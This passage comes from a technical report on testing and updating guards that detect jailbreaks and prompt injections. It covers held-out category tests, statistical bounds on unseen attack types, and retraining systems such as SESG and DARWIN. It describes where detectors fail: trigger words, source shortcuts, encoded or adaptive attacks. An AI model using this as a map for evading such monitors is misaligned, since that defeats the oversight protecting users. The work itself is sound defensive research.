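Fomin also tried seven standard ways to make a classifier rely less on the source of its data. The table shows how each changed average accuracy on left-out datasets.

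| Change to training | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Penalize activations that let a second classifier identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts in inverse proportion to the size of their dataset | −1.0 |
| Weight them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
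| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21 points on one collection of email attacks but lowered it by 34 points on attacks in tool outputs. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset therefore also seem to carry some information about attacks, which makes it hard to remove the dataset information without losing attack information. Fomin tried only a limited range of settings for each method, so a better version might work.

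Datasets with a single label explain only part of the accuracy gap, which still averaged 12.5 points across five datasets with a more even mix of malicious and harmless prompts. Some leakage also remained in the stricter test, because 10.5% of the benchmark consists of harmless prompts that appear in more than one dataset. Removing these copies would probably widen the gap.

### Leaving out categories instead of datasets

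In an appendix, Fomin left out all the datasets in a category at once. The categories are broader than those of Giarrusso and colleagues, and one consists of harmless prompts.

| Category | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (two datasets) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (two) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections in emails, documents and tool outputs (three) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
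| Harmless prompts (five) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Overall, leaving out whole categories lowered AUC by 2.8 points more than leaving out single datasets. Leaving out single datasets had already lowered it by 8.4 points compared with cross-validation, so most of the drop came from moving to a new source. For injections, training on other datasets from the same category had hardly helped. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests and resemble each other, so leaving out only one made the test too easy.

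The jailbreak result is weaker evidence. Fomin's jailbreak category contains two datasets, but the Jayavibhav and Qualifire datasets also include jailbreaks and apparently stayed in training. The probe may therefore have been trained on many jailbreaks even when that category was left out, which could explain why accuracy fell by only one point.

If each attack category comes from a different dataset, leaving out a category also leaves out its source, and the developer cannot tell which one caused a drop in detection. Separating the two effects requires at least two sources per category and some sources that cover several categories. The developer can then test the guard on a known category from a new source, a new category from a known source, and a new category from a new source. Suppose the guard detects 95% of attacks in a random split, 75% when only the source is new, and 70% when both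 are new. The new source then accounts for 20 of the 25 percentage points lost, so collecting the same categories from more sources should help more than adding categories.

### Instruction patterns and trigger words

In controlled experiments, Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2026) trained classifiers on activations from open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined one harmless dataset with one collection of plain harmful requests. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets.

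Detection fell sharply on requests from other collections. On Llama 3.1 8B, one classifier detected 42% of AdvBench requests and 29% of HarmBench requests, while a second, trained on a different harmful collection, detected 15% and 8%. None of these requests used a jailbreak technique, and they differed from the training requests only in who had written them and how.

After training on many sources, Fomin's probe on the same model detected 91% of requests in AdvBench and 43% in HarmBench when each dataset was left out. These results overstate the benefit of varied training data, because the two datasets are similar and one stayed in training while the other was tested. With both left out, the probe detected 45% of their requests.

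Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the requests with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. A classifier that detected harm would have accepted the new versions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier correctly accepted only 21% of the rewritten AdvBench requests. Across three models and four collections, the acceptance rate ranged from 8% to 37%.

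When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to change how they gave instructions, the Llama classifier accepted 96% of them, which suggests it was responding to style. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had learned instructional patterns, such as typical ways of phrasing and structuring a request. It may instead have accepted the paraphrases because they looked more like its harmless training data, which came from Alpaca, a dataset written by a language model.

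The classifiers also relied on trigger words. They flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

The models themselves contained information that the classifiers lacked. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether requests from AdvBench and HarmBench were harmful, they answered correctly 96.5% to 99.8% of the time. Direct questions worked less well on hidden attacks. In Fomin's tests, Llama 3.1 8B detected only 11% of injections hidden in other material. Rewording the question raised this to 93% but also raised the false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%.

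### The same requests in training and test

Leaving a technique out of training does not test whether the guard generalizes to it if the test prompts reuse harmful requests that appear in the training data under other techniques. The guard may recognise the request and appear to have generalized to the disguise. The developer can check for this by comparing how often the guard detects the left-out technique when the request is in the training data and when it is new. If the rates are 90% and 50%, only the 50% measures detection of attacks in which both the technique and the request are unfamiliar.

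A related problem arises when the test data contain too few different requests. All 500 SAA prompts in the original test of Zhang and colleagues' detector contain the same request and differ mainly in their suffixes. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a new test set of 850 different requests. The detector caught 11% of these on Llama 2, 0.7% on Llama 3 and 2% on Vicuna, so the repeated request had not caused its failure. Removing the suffixes raised detection to 94% on Llama 2 and 97% on Llama 3.

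### Datasets with only one label

A guard can succeed by recognising the source of the harmless prompts, as it could with WildChat in the Rapid Response experiment. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks, with no false positives. The families may well have a sign in common, since they all pursue the same goal. But the harmless prompts for training and testing again came from one pool, so the detector could also have succeeded by recognising their source.

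The developer can look for shortcuts by training a simple classifier on word counts. When Wang and colleagues did this, most of their classifiers were more than 95% accurate on prompts from the training datasets. If such a classifier does as well as the guard on the left-out attacks, the test is too easy to show that the guard has learned more than word patterns. A more direct check is to test the guard on harmless prompts that resemble the attacks and share their format, because it can no longer label a prompt correctly just by recognising its source.

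A very low score can also mislead. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from Protect AI had a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and zero on JBB-Behaviors. The paper attributes the gap to memorization, but JBB-Behaviors contains plain harmful requests, and the detector is meant to find prompt injections. Fomin found that it caught 74% of jailbreaks and no plain harmful requests. A left-out group should contain only attacks that the guard is supposed to stop.

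### Thresholds tuned on the test group

Changing a detector's threshold slightly after seeing the test results can turn a failure into a success. On Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues' detector caught 11% of the original SAA prompts at a measured false positive rate of 5.4%. With a threshold that gave a false positive rate of 7.6%, it would have caught all of them. A researcher who picked the best threshold on the test data could therefore report that the detector caught every original SAA prompt.

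AUC does not reveal this problem because it summarizes performance across all thresholds. The detector's AUC for SAA on Llama 2 was 0.94. Averaged over all twelve families, its AUC was 0.935, but it caught only 57% of attacks at a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate, and 12.5% at one meant to give 1%.

A reader can find this fault in a published test by checking which data was used to set the threshold. Liu, for example, set each detector's threshold on the harmless half of the test data and acknowledged that this favours the detectors. A threshold chosen in advance can still be wrong if the harmless data used to choose it is unrealistic. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold for a 5% false positive rate on a curated set of instructions, the rate on real users' prompts was between 12% and 27%, depending on the model.

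### A weak judge of harm

Testing a guard alone only requires recording whether it blocked each attack. Testing refusal training, or a guard and model together, also requires a judge to decide which answers are harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that judges define success differently, so one may count an answer as a successful attack when another does not.

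Judges can make large errors. On the human-labelled answers in *JailMeter*, the judge from the HarmBench benchmark identified 81% of the successful attacks, but only 53% of the answers it marked as successes were correctly marked. These figures imply a measured success rate of about 34% when the true rate was 22%. *JailMeter* counts only complete answers as successes, so the judge would score better under a looser definition. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that the HarmBench judge had marked as harmful and found that only three contained harmful content that someone could act on.

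A judge's errors distort a held-out test most when they differ between categories. If the left-out category makes the model answer in code, a judge that cannot read the code may count harmful answers as refusals, and the defence will seem to generalize well. Reading a sample of answers from each group by hand can help the developer catch such errors. Using a different judge for testing than for training also helps. Reš and colleagues used the same one for both, and warn that their defence may have adapted to its preferences.

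### Attacks that already fail without the defence

Some attacks rarely work even on an undefended model. Suppose a defence halves the success rate of every attack. The success rate for one left-out category might fall from 90% to 45%, and for another from 4% to 2%. A reader who saw only the final rates could conclude that the defence generalizes much better to the second category.

Reš and colleagues found differences of this kind when they ran their 22 attacks on 33 undefended open models. A judge scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance. The median score was 10 for two attacks, one that rewrites the request and one that uses random search to find a suffix. It was at most 4 for an attack that uses several languages and for plain requests without a jailbreak. With the defence in place, the median for a cipher attack fell from 9 to 2, but the median for random search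 fell only from 10 to 8. An average over all attacks therefore depends on which attacks the benchmark contains as well as on the defence.

A category can also stop working as models improve. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried three well-known persona attacks five times on each of 100 harmful requests. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, gave harmful answers to between 95 and 100 of the requests under these attacks, and to 58 without a jailbreak. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to none under the attacks and to seven without them. A developer who left role-play out of training and tested only these attacks on GPT-4o would measure an attack success rate of zero with or without a defence.

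The developer should therefore first run every left-out attack on the undefended model, alongside plain requests, and report both success rates next to the attack's success rate on the defended model. If a group of attacks succeeds no more often than plain requests on the undefended model, it needs stronger attacks before it can test the defence. A guard's detection rate on such a group can still be informative, since the guard may flag a prompt whether or not the model would have answered it.

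## How many held-out categories a test needs

A held-out category test with a thousand prompts from ten categories gives strong evidence about those ten and much weaker evidence about an eleventh. A guard that catches one prompt in a category will probably catch most of the others, so each further prompt from that category adds less information. How well the test predicts a guard's performance on new categories therefore depends on the number of categories as well as the number of prompts.

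### What a thousand prompts are worth

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results within a category are:

ρ = variance between categories / (variance between categories + variance within them)

If ρ is 0, knowing that the guard caught one prompt doesn't help predict whether it will catch others in the same category, and if ρ is 1, the guard catches all or none of each category. With an average detection rate of 80% and ρ = 0.3, detection rates for individual categories have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

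The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of the average result, compared with the same number of independent prompts. With m prompts in each category,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 prompts in each of ten categories and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The thousand prompts therefore give as much information as 1,000/30.7, or about 33, independent ones. The standard error of an 80% detection rate is 7 percentage points, not the 1.3 given by the formula for independent prompts.

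Writing more prompts for the same categories hardly helps. If results within a category have a correlation of 0.3, ten categories with ten prompts each are equivalent to 27 independent prompts, and even an unlimited number of prompts in those categories would be equivalent to only 10/0.3, or about 33. Spreading a thousand prompts over 50 categories, with 20 in each, makes them equivalent to 149.

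### How large the correlation is in practice

Ordinary tests of language models have the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the results. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which corresponds to a design effect of 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

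Fomin's results give a rough estimate of 0.2 for ρ in attack detection. Six of the left-out datasets contain only malicious prompts, and the Llama probe's detection rate on them ranged from 43% to 99%. The average of the six rates is 73%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points if all 23,000 or so prompts are treated as independent. If each dataset is treated as one observation, the standard error is 8.6 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 95%. Some of the variation comes from differences in source and format, because these are datasets rather than attack categories.

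Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a guideline of about 50 clusters and notes that with 11 to 20, a significance test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. For small tests with clustered questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly. A developer with only ten categories should at least publish all ten detection rates.

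The correction matters only for claims that go beyond the categories tested. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. A test with a thousand prompts can measure a guard's accuracy precisely on ten particular categories.

Attacks that share components also count for less than the same number of unrelated attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* discounts jailbreaks based on how many building blocks they share, excluding any that all of them use. Its formula counts ten equally weighted jailbreaks with an overlap of 0.3 between every pair as 2.7 distinct ones.

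### When no category defeats the guard

An average detection rate doesn't show how many new categories would defeat the guard. To estimate that, the developer first has to define defeat, for example as a detection rate below 80%. If a share p of all categories would defeat the guard, the chance that k randomly chosen categories include none of them is (1 − p)^k. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound after a test with no failures:

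p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For ten categories, the bound is 26%. If a quarter of all categories would defeat the guard, a test of ten would still find no failures about 6% of the time. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 categories, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. For k categories, the bound is approximately 3/k when k is more than about 30.

Existing taxonomies have too few categories to put a low upper bound on a guard's failure rate. If a guard passed on all seven of Giarrusso and colleagues' categories, the upper bound on its failure rate for new categories would be 35%. Passing on all 35 of Kirch and colleagues' attack methods would give a bound of 8%, but that bound applies to new methods, many of which might belong to familiar categories.

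One failure in ten categories raises the upper bound from 26% to 39%, and a developer who finds one failure needs 93 categories in total to lower the bound to 5%. The number of tests needed also depends on the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests systems trained by trial and error, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure are enough for a bound of 5% at 90% confidence.

The bound also depends on what the developer counts. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms from an automated evaluator across 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately under each set of conditions gives 54 cases and a bound of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the 54-case count as descriptive. It says the bound does not cover new classes of component.

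A clean result on prompts likewise supports a claim only about prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench collection, the formula puts the rate of harmful answers below 0.57%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that such calculations assume roughly independent trials. If the 520 prompts all use one technique, they provide almost no evidence about how many other techniques would work.

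Kaur also calculates how much a test without failures should change a developer's mind. Suppose the developer is unsure whether 10% or 5% of categories would defeat the guard. Kaur's formula multiplies the odds in favour of 5% by (0.95/0.90)^k, where k is the number of categories tested without a failure. This factor is only 1.7 for 10 categories, but about 24 for 59.

Each category still needs enough prompts to show whether it defeats the guard. With 20 prompts and a pass mark of 80%, a guard that detects 60% of a category's attacks would pass by luck about 5% of the time. With 100 prompts, it would pass less than once in 10,000 tests.

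### If the categories are not a random sample

The zero-failure bound assumes that the developer draws categories at random from the same population as future ones. In practice, developers test categories that have already been identified. Giarrusso and colleagues' students had too little time and computing power to run automated searches, so their conversations could not represent attacks found that way, however many the team collected.

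Suppose automated methods make up 30% of all attack categories and all of them defeat a certain guard. A developer who collects 59 categories from human conversations might see no failures and report an upper bound of 5% on the share of categories that defeat the guard, although the true share is at least 30%. Collecting more categories from the same source would lower the reported bound and make it more misleading.

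Leaving out each category in turn means that every result comes from a different guard, so the bound describes guards trained on all but one of the categories. The final guard, trained on all of them, may do better or worse. The results also depend on one another, since any two of these guards share most of their training data. A developer can avoid both problems by permanently setting aside some categories and testing only the final guard on them, but then can't use those categories for training.

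### Estimating what has not appeared yet

A developer who keeps a record of attacks can estimate how often new techniques will turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed, is

share of future observations that belong to unseen types ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of observations

If 14 of 200 recorded attacks are each the only example of their technique, an estimated 7% or so (14/200) of the next attacks from the same source should use a technique not in the record. On average, a new technique would appear after about 14 more attacks.

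This works because each recorded attack can be treated as if it were the next one and compared with the other 199. For 14 of the 200 attacks, the technique doesn't appear among the others, so it would have been new to someone who had seen only those. That makes 14 in 200 a natural estimate of the chance that the next attack uses a new technique.

The estimate is rough when few attacks have been recorded. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case average squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n for n observations. For 200 attacks, the typical error could therefore be as large as 5.6 percentage points, nearly the size of the estimate. With 2,000 attacks, it would be at most 1.8 points.

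If the guard blocked all 200 recorded attacks, and it always blocks either every attack that uses a given technique or none, then only attacks that use new techniques can succeed. The guard may block some of those too, so 7% is an estimated upper limit on the share of future attacks that succeed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a similar limit for software errors.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought the method to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates many inputs to find faults in other software. In tests on six programs, totalling 8.2 months of computing, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer generated more inputs. They apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. For example, if it never makes files above a certain length, the estimates do not cover faults that only longer files would trigger.

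Böhme's fuzzer also learned from its results, which can make predictions inaccurate. After ten minutes on one program, it had run 70.5% of the statements, and a related formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes. The fuzzer reached 83.3% because it had found productive inputs and built on them. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later research in which existing methods significantly underestimated the risk of undiscovered bugs when the fuzzer used such feedback.

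### Deciding when to stop testing

Developers rarely fix the length of a test in advance. They check the results as they arrive and stop when the results seem good enough, which gives an ordinary 95% bound many chances to be wrong. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound on the probability that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. This bound remains valid however often the developer checks it.

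In a simplified version of their method, the developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and repeatedly bets against the claim that at least 5% of sessions will reveal a new kind of failure. With the largest allowed bet, the stake grows by 5% after each session that reveals no new kind of failure and falls to a twentieth of its value after each session that does. While the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the developer can reject the claim if it does.

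Reaching 20 takes 62 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, compared with 59 in a test of fixed length, so being able to check after every session requires three more sessions in the best case. One new kind of failure would set the developer back by about 62 sessions, so Li and colleagues' full method averages over smaller bets and later starting points.

They tested it on about 5,000 coding sessions between people and AI agents. A language model identified the failures, which they grouped into 538 kinds. On average, the bound fell below 10% after 3,045 sessions. When the team used a cheaper automated judge and verified only some of its answers, they needed 896 verified labels instead of 3,045, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

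The method also works when the mix of tasks in the test differs from the mix in real use, provided the difference is limited and the developer knows what it is. Developers do not get this information from attackers. Li and colleagues also note that the bound treats all failures alike, so a very rare failure could still do enormous damage.

### Why these figures are best cases

An upper bound on the share of attack categories that defeat a guard does not limit the share of attacks that succeed, because attackers concentrate on what works. If 5% of categories defeat a guard, even an attacker who tries categories at random has a 51% chance of finding one that works within 14 categories and a 95% chance within 59.

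Averages over variants hide a similar risk. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting the best variant's success rate and the share of requests for which at least one variant works. If each of ten variants succeeds on a different 5% of requests, both the average and the best success rate are 5%, but an attacker who tries all ten succeeds on half of the requests.

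Categories can also be divided more or less finely, whereas animal species are roughly fixed units. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied Good–Turing reasoning to data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 activities by the sensor's tilt gave 44 types, and dividing those by intensity of movement gave 78. The share of data in poorly covered types rose with each division. With still finer types, about 95% of real use fell into types with fewer than five examples.

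The same 200 jailbreaks could likewise give very different estimates depending on how the developer sorts them. With seven broad categories, each category might contain at least two examples, and the Good–Turing estimate would be zero. If every new persona counted as a technique, most of the attacks might be the only one of their kind, and the estimate would be above one half. Splitting categories also makes k larger in the zero-failure formula without adding evidence. Neither the estimate nor the formula's result means much unless the developer fixed the categories in advance.

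Any fixed test is limited in what it can establish, because its prompts don't change in response to the defence as an adaptive attacker's do. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that an attacker who reads each response and revises the next attempt can learn where a defence is weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that twelve published defences failed against adaptive attackers.

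A test with adaptive attackers can also provide more evidence per attempt. In an example from Kaur, a team of testers would break a weak defence 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the odds that the defence is strong rise ninefold. With a fixed set of prompts, if the weak defence fails on 0.1% of them and the strong one on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to raise the odds as much. But if the testers would break both defences equally often, their failure doesn't change the odds. The evidence also applies only to attackers with similar skill, time and computing power.

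### What a tester may claim

The claims below assume that ρ is 0.3, that the tester chose the categories at random and judged each one correctly, and that none of the categories defeated the guard. The claims apply to new categories from the same population, but not to adaptive attackers.

| Held-out categories | Prompts in each | Independent prompts the set is worth | Claim at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
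| 1 | 1,000 | 3 | Nothing useful, since up to 95% of categories could defeat the guard |
| 10 | 100 | 33 | At most 26% of categories would defeat the guard |
| 10 | 1,000 | 33 | Still at most 26% |
| 20 | 50 | 64 | At most 14% |
| 59 | 20 | 176 | At most 5% |
| 299 | 20 | 893 | At most 1% |

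## Updating a deployed defence as attacks change

A guard that stops every attack in a test of ten held-out categories could still fail on a quarter of all other categories. A developer can accept that some new attacks will succeed and update the guard as they appear, instead of collecting enough examples to rule out such failures. Protection then depends less on how many examples the developer has at release than on how soon someone notices a new attack and how long the update takes.

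### How a fixed detector ages

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a detector goes out of date. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023, trained a detector on the first month's data, and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The jailbreaks are less varied than their number suggests, because about 3,000 of them come from only 76 texts posted on the website JailbreakChat. The team simulated daily use by drawing ten texts a day, favouring those whose votes were high or rising fast, and adding a different harmful request to each. Each text appears about 40 times on average, and a detector that has learned one copy can easily recognise the rest. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, so the detector may also have learned to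 recognise their source, as the guard in the Rapid Response experiment could have done.

All the jailbreaks are single messages that people wrote to work with many different requests. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector, but a real attacker could keep rewording a prompt until it passed. The detector might then become outdated much faster.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

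Labelling every new prompt by hand would be expensive, so the team used self-training. Each week, the current detector labels all the new prompts. The developer treats those labels as correct, adds the prompts to the training data and trains a new detector. People label only the first month of data.

Retraining the defence each week on its own labels cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining on correct labels for every prompt did no better.

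Suppose a detector blocks any prompt that scores above 0.5. A new jailbreak borrows much of its wording from an old one and scores 0.8, so the detector labels it an attack. After retraining on this example, the detector also recognises the new wording, so a later jailbreak that would have scored 0.4 scores 0.7. The detector can keep up with a series of small changes in this way, even if the last jailbreak looks nothing like the first.

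But if a wholly new jailbreak scores 0.2, the detector labels it harmless. The next detector then trains on that wrong label and gives similar prompts even lower scores.

Self-training also needs a good starting point. The dataset contains about 390 jailbreaks a month, or 90 a week. The table shows detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Human-labelled data at the start | No retraining | Weekly retraining on own labels | Weekly retraining on correct labels |
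|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |

With only a week of labelled data, self-training did not help. Retraining every two months instead of every week lowered the detection rate further, to 96.3%. Retraining on only the half of each week's prompts that the detector was least sure about, to save computation, also hurt detection. The rate was 97.8% even with a month of labelled data at the start. The team ran most of these comparisons only once, and the interval around the 98.0% figure is two points either way, so differences of half a point mean little. The gap between 97.5% and 99.8% is more persuasive, because correct labels removed it.

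### Noticing attacks that the detector misses

A detector cannot find its own blind spots by checking its own labels. Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate monitor that looks for the effect of a jailbreak instead of its wording:

1. The monitor checks whether the model's answer is harmful, and ignores the prompt if it is not.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
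3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, into the same surrounding text and sends them to a small language model.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

Counting kinds of harm prevents the monitor from mistakenly reporting a reusable jailbreak when the model keeps answering the original request instead of the inserted ones. In that case, all ten answers are harmful, but they concern the same subject.

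At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had obtained harmful answers. It was less accurate than the self-trained detector on the main dataset but much better on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that the dataset didn't include. The monitor found 79% of successful GCG attacks and 51% of successful AutoDAN attacks, while the detector found 14% and 10%.

On a service with 100,000 messages a day, a 1% false positive rate means about 1,000 false alarms daily, so the monitor is better suited to alerting staff than to blocking messages. It also finds a jailbreak only after the model has answered, and it misses jailbreaks written for a single request. If an attacker gets the model to answer in code, the first step may fail too.

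Another approach is to look for unfamiliar prompts. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small guard that averages its internal features separately over safe and unsafe training prompts. It then measures how far each new prompt lies from the nearer average, allowing for the spread of the training data. A prompt further out than 99% of the training prompts triggers an update.

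In a test with ten jailbreak techniques, 95.5% of the attacks triggered an update. The reported precision implies that about 3.5% of ordinary prompts also triggered one. The guard had been trained to recognize unfamiliar prompts using 17,176 jailbreaks from a public collection, which may have included techniques similar to some of the ten.

Unfamiliar wording is a poor sign of a new harm category, because people often ask about new harms in ordinary language. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's new threats, two of the three new harm categories never triggered an update. Its F1 was 19 on false claims about which country a territory belongs to, and 70 on dangerous safety advice. Ming and colleagues were comparing AdaptiveGuard with their own system, and Yang and colleagues had designed AdaptiveGuard for jailbreaks, but the failure follows directly from how its trigger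 works.

Sangfor's system looks for unfamiliar subjects instead. It compares the meaning of each conversation with that of the ten most similar training samples and sets aside any conversation that is unusually distant from them. It then groups these conversations and shows staff any group with at least 30. The system may therefore let through dozens of messages about a new harm before it alerts anyone. Ming and colleagues say that, in practice, customers report most such gaps.

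### Six updates at Sangfor

Sangfor has used its SESG system as the main way to update its guard since April 2026. Staff spend about two hours confirming a threat and preparing at least 30 examples. The system then takes five hours to generate about 4,000 samples, three to check and select them, and six to train the guard. The full update takes 16 hours, or 24 if the guard needs another round of corrective training. The same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand.

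Over two months, 15 new threats required an update, and the system handled 14 of them without engineers taking over. Staff could previously handle three or four a month, so without the system the backlog would have grown by about four a month.

These figures come from a team that includes the vendor's staff. The 16 to 24 hours exclude the time before someone notices the threat. Success means a high score on a test set, so the figures do not show how many attacks succeeded before or after each update.

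Ming and colleagues tested every version of the guard on six of the threats, including those that version had not yet trained on. The table lists the threats in the order the guard was updated for them and gives its F1 on each.

| New threat | Original guard | Just before its own update | Just after its own update | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 73 | 73 | 97 | 96 |
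| False territorial claims | 22 | 25 | 99 | 99 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61 | 70 | 99 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 | 98 |
| Role-play | 84 | 87 | 98 | 98 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58 | 69 | 97 | 97 |

Updating the guard for one threat improved its performance on others only slightly. Five such updates, which drew on about 20,000 generated samples before selection, raised F1 on the mathematical disguise by 11 points. The update for that disguise then raised F1 by another 28. The starting scores may be lower than they would be on typical traffic, because the team built the test sets largely from messages the deployed guard had misjudged. Still, the small gains before each threat's own update suggest that this guard generalizes poorly to new kinds of attack and relies on quick updates.

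The guard's high scores on published attacks do not contradict this, because each of those attacks uses a technique that an update had targeted.

### Updating from very few attacks

AdaptiveGuard updates a small set of added weights after every unfamiliar prompt. For each of the ten techniques, Yang and colleagues trained it on one attack at a time and tested it on 50 others that used the same technique. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two attacks (range 2 to 38). It adapted most slowly to requests encoded in Base64 or translated into Zulu.

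The two attacks are observed examples of a technique, so this count is comparable to the single example in the Rapid Response experiment. But every prompt in the updates was an attack, so the guard could have reached its best detection rate by learning to block everything in Base64. The study's check for false positives would not have revealed this, because it used ordinary, undisguised prompts. In live use, an unfamiliar but harmless message could also trigger an update, and the guard would learn to block more messages like it unless someone first labelled it harmless.

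*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that learns without retraining. It stores known jailbreaks and blocks prompts that closely resemble them. It also compares prompts with summaries of published techniques, then screens the model's answer. When the answer check catches an attack that the prompt checks missed, the system adds the prompt to its store.

The prompt checks caught 3.3% of attacks with an empty store, and 80% after the system had processed about 90 attacks from a mixture of techniques. A few examples were enough for attacks built on fixed templates, but detection stayed much lower for PAIR and a related method that rewrite each prompt step by step. The full system wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts.

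This method can learn only from attacks that the answer check catches. In a separate test on jailbreaks that obtained harmful answers, the answer check caught 16% of those that had passed the prompt checks. At that rate, about five attacks would succeed for every one added to the store. The checks also add about ten seconds and 0.9 cents to each message that goes through all of them, which comes to $900 a day for 100,000 such messages.

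### Attacking each new version before release

A developer can also generate new attacks instead of waiting for them. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a guard with an automated attacker whose collection of techniques grows from 50 to 200. In each of 20 rounds, the attacker disguises harmful and harmless requests until the guard misjudges them or the attempts run out. The guard then trains on the results and the undisguised requests.

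Each of the 20 rounds uses 500 examples, 25 of which are disguised attacks, so training takes 500 disguised attacks in all. This small number is possible partly because the guard starts from Qwen3Guard, an existing guard that detected an average of 84.7% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks. After the 20 rounds, it detected 95.0%. Training on a fixed set of the same size, made by the final version of the attacker, raised detection only to 89.6%. Choosing each batch to exploit the current guard's weaknesses therefore roughly doubled the improvement without using more examples.

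Qi and colleagues also tested the guard on families of attack excluded from both the attacker's development and the guard's training. The success rate of these attacks fell from 54% against an early version of the guard to 26% against the final one. When the attacker was limited to the first 50 techniques, the rate fell only to 49%. A wider range of techniques thus gave partial protection against unfamiliar ones.

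Harmless requests make up nine tenths of the training data and keep the guard from rejecting too many harmless requests in use. The final guard accepted 80% of benchmark requests that were harmless but designed to resemble harmful ones. It accepted 59% when the team trained it on undisguised harmless requests, and 25% when they trained it without any harmless requests. In both cases, it detected a larger share of harmful prompts than the final guard did.

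### Checking each update

An update can make a guard miss attacks it used to catch, or block more harmless messages. Sangfor reduces the first risk by training every version from the same base model on the data kept from all previous rounds. Engineers can discard a bad update and return to the previous version. The drawback is that the training set grows every round, even though the system keeps only 50% to 70% of each new batch.

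SESG releases an update automatically if F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points since the last version. If F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new data. In all other cases, it applies corrective training and retests the guard.

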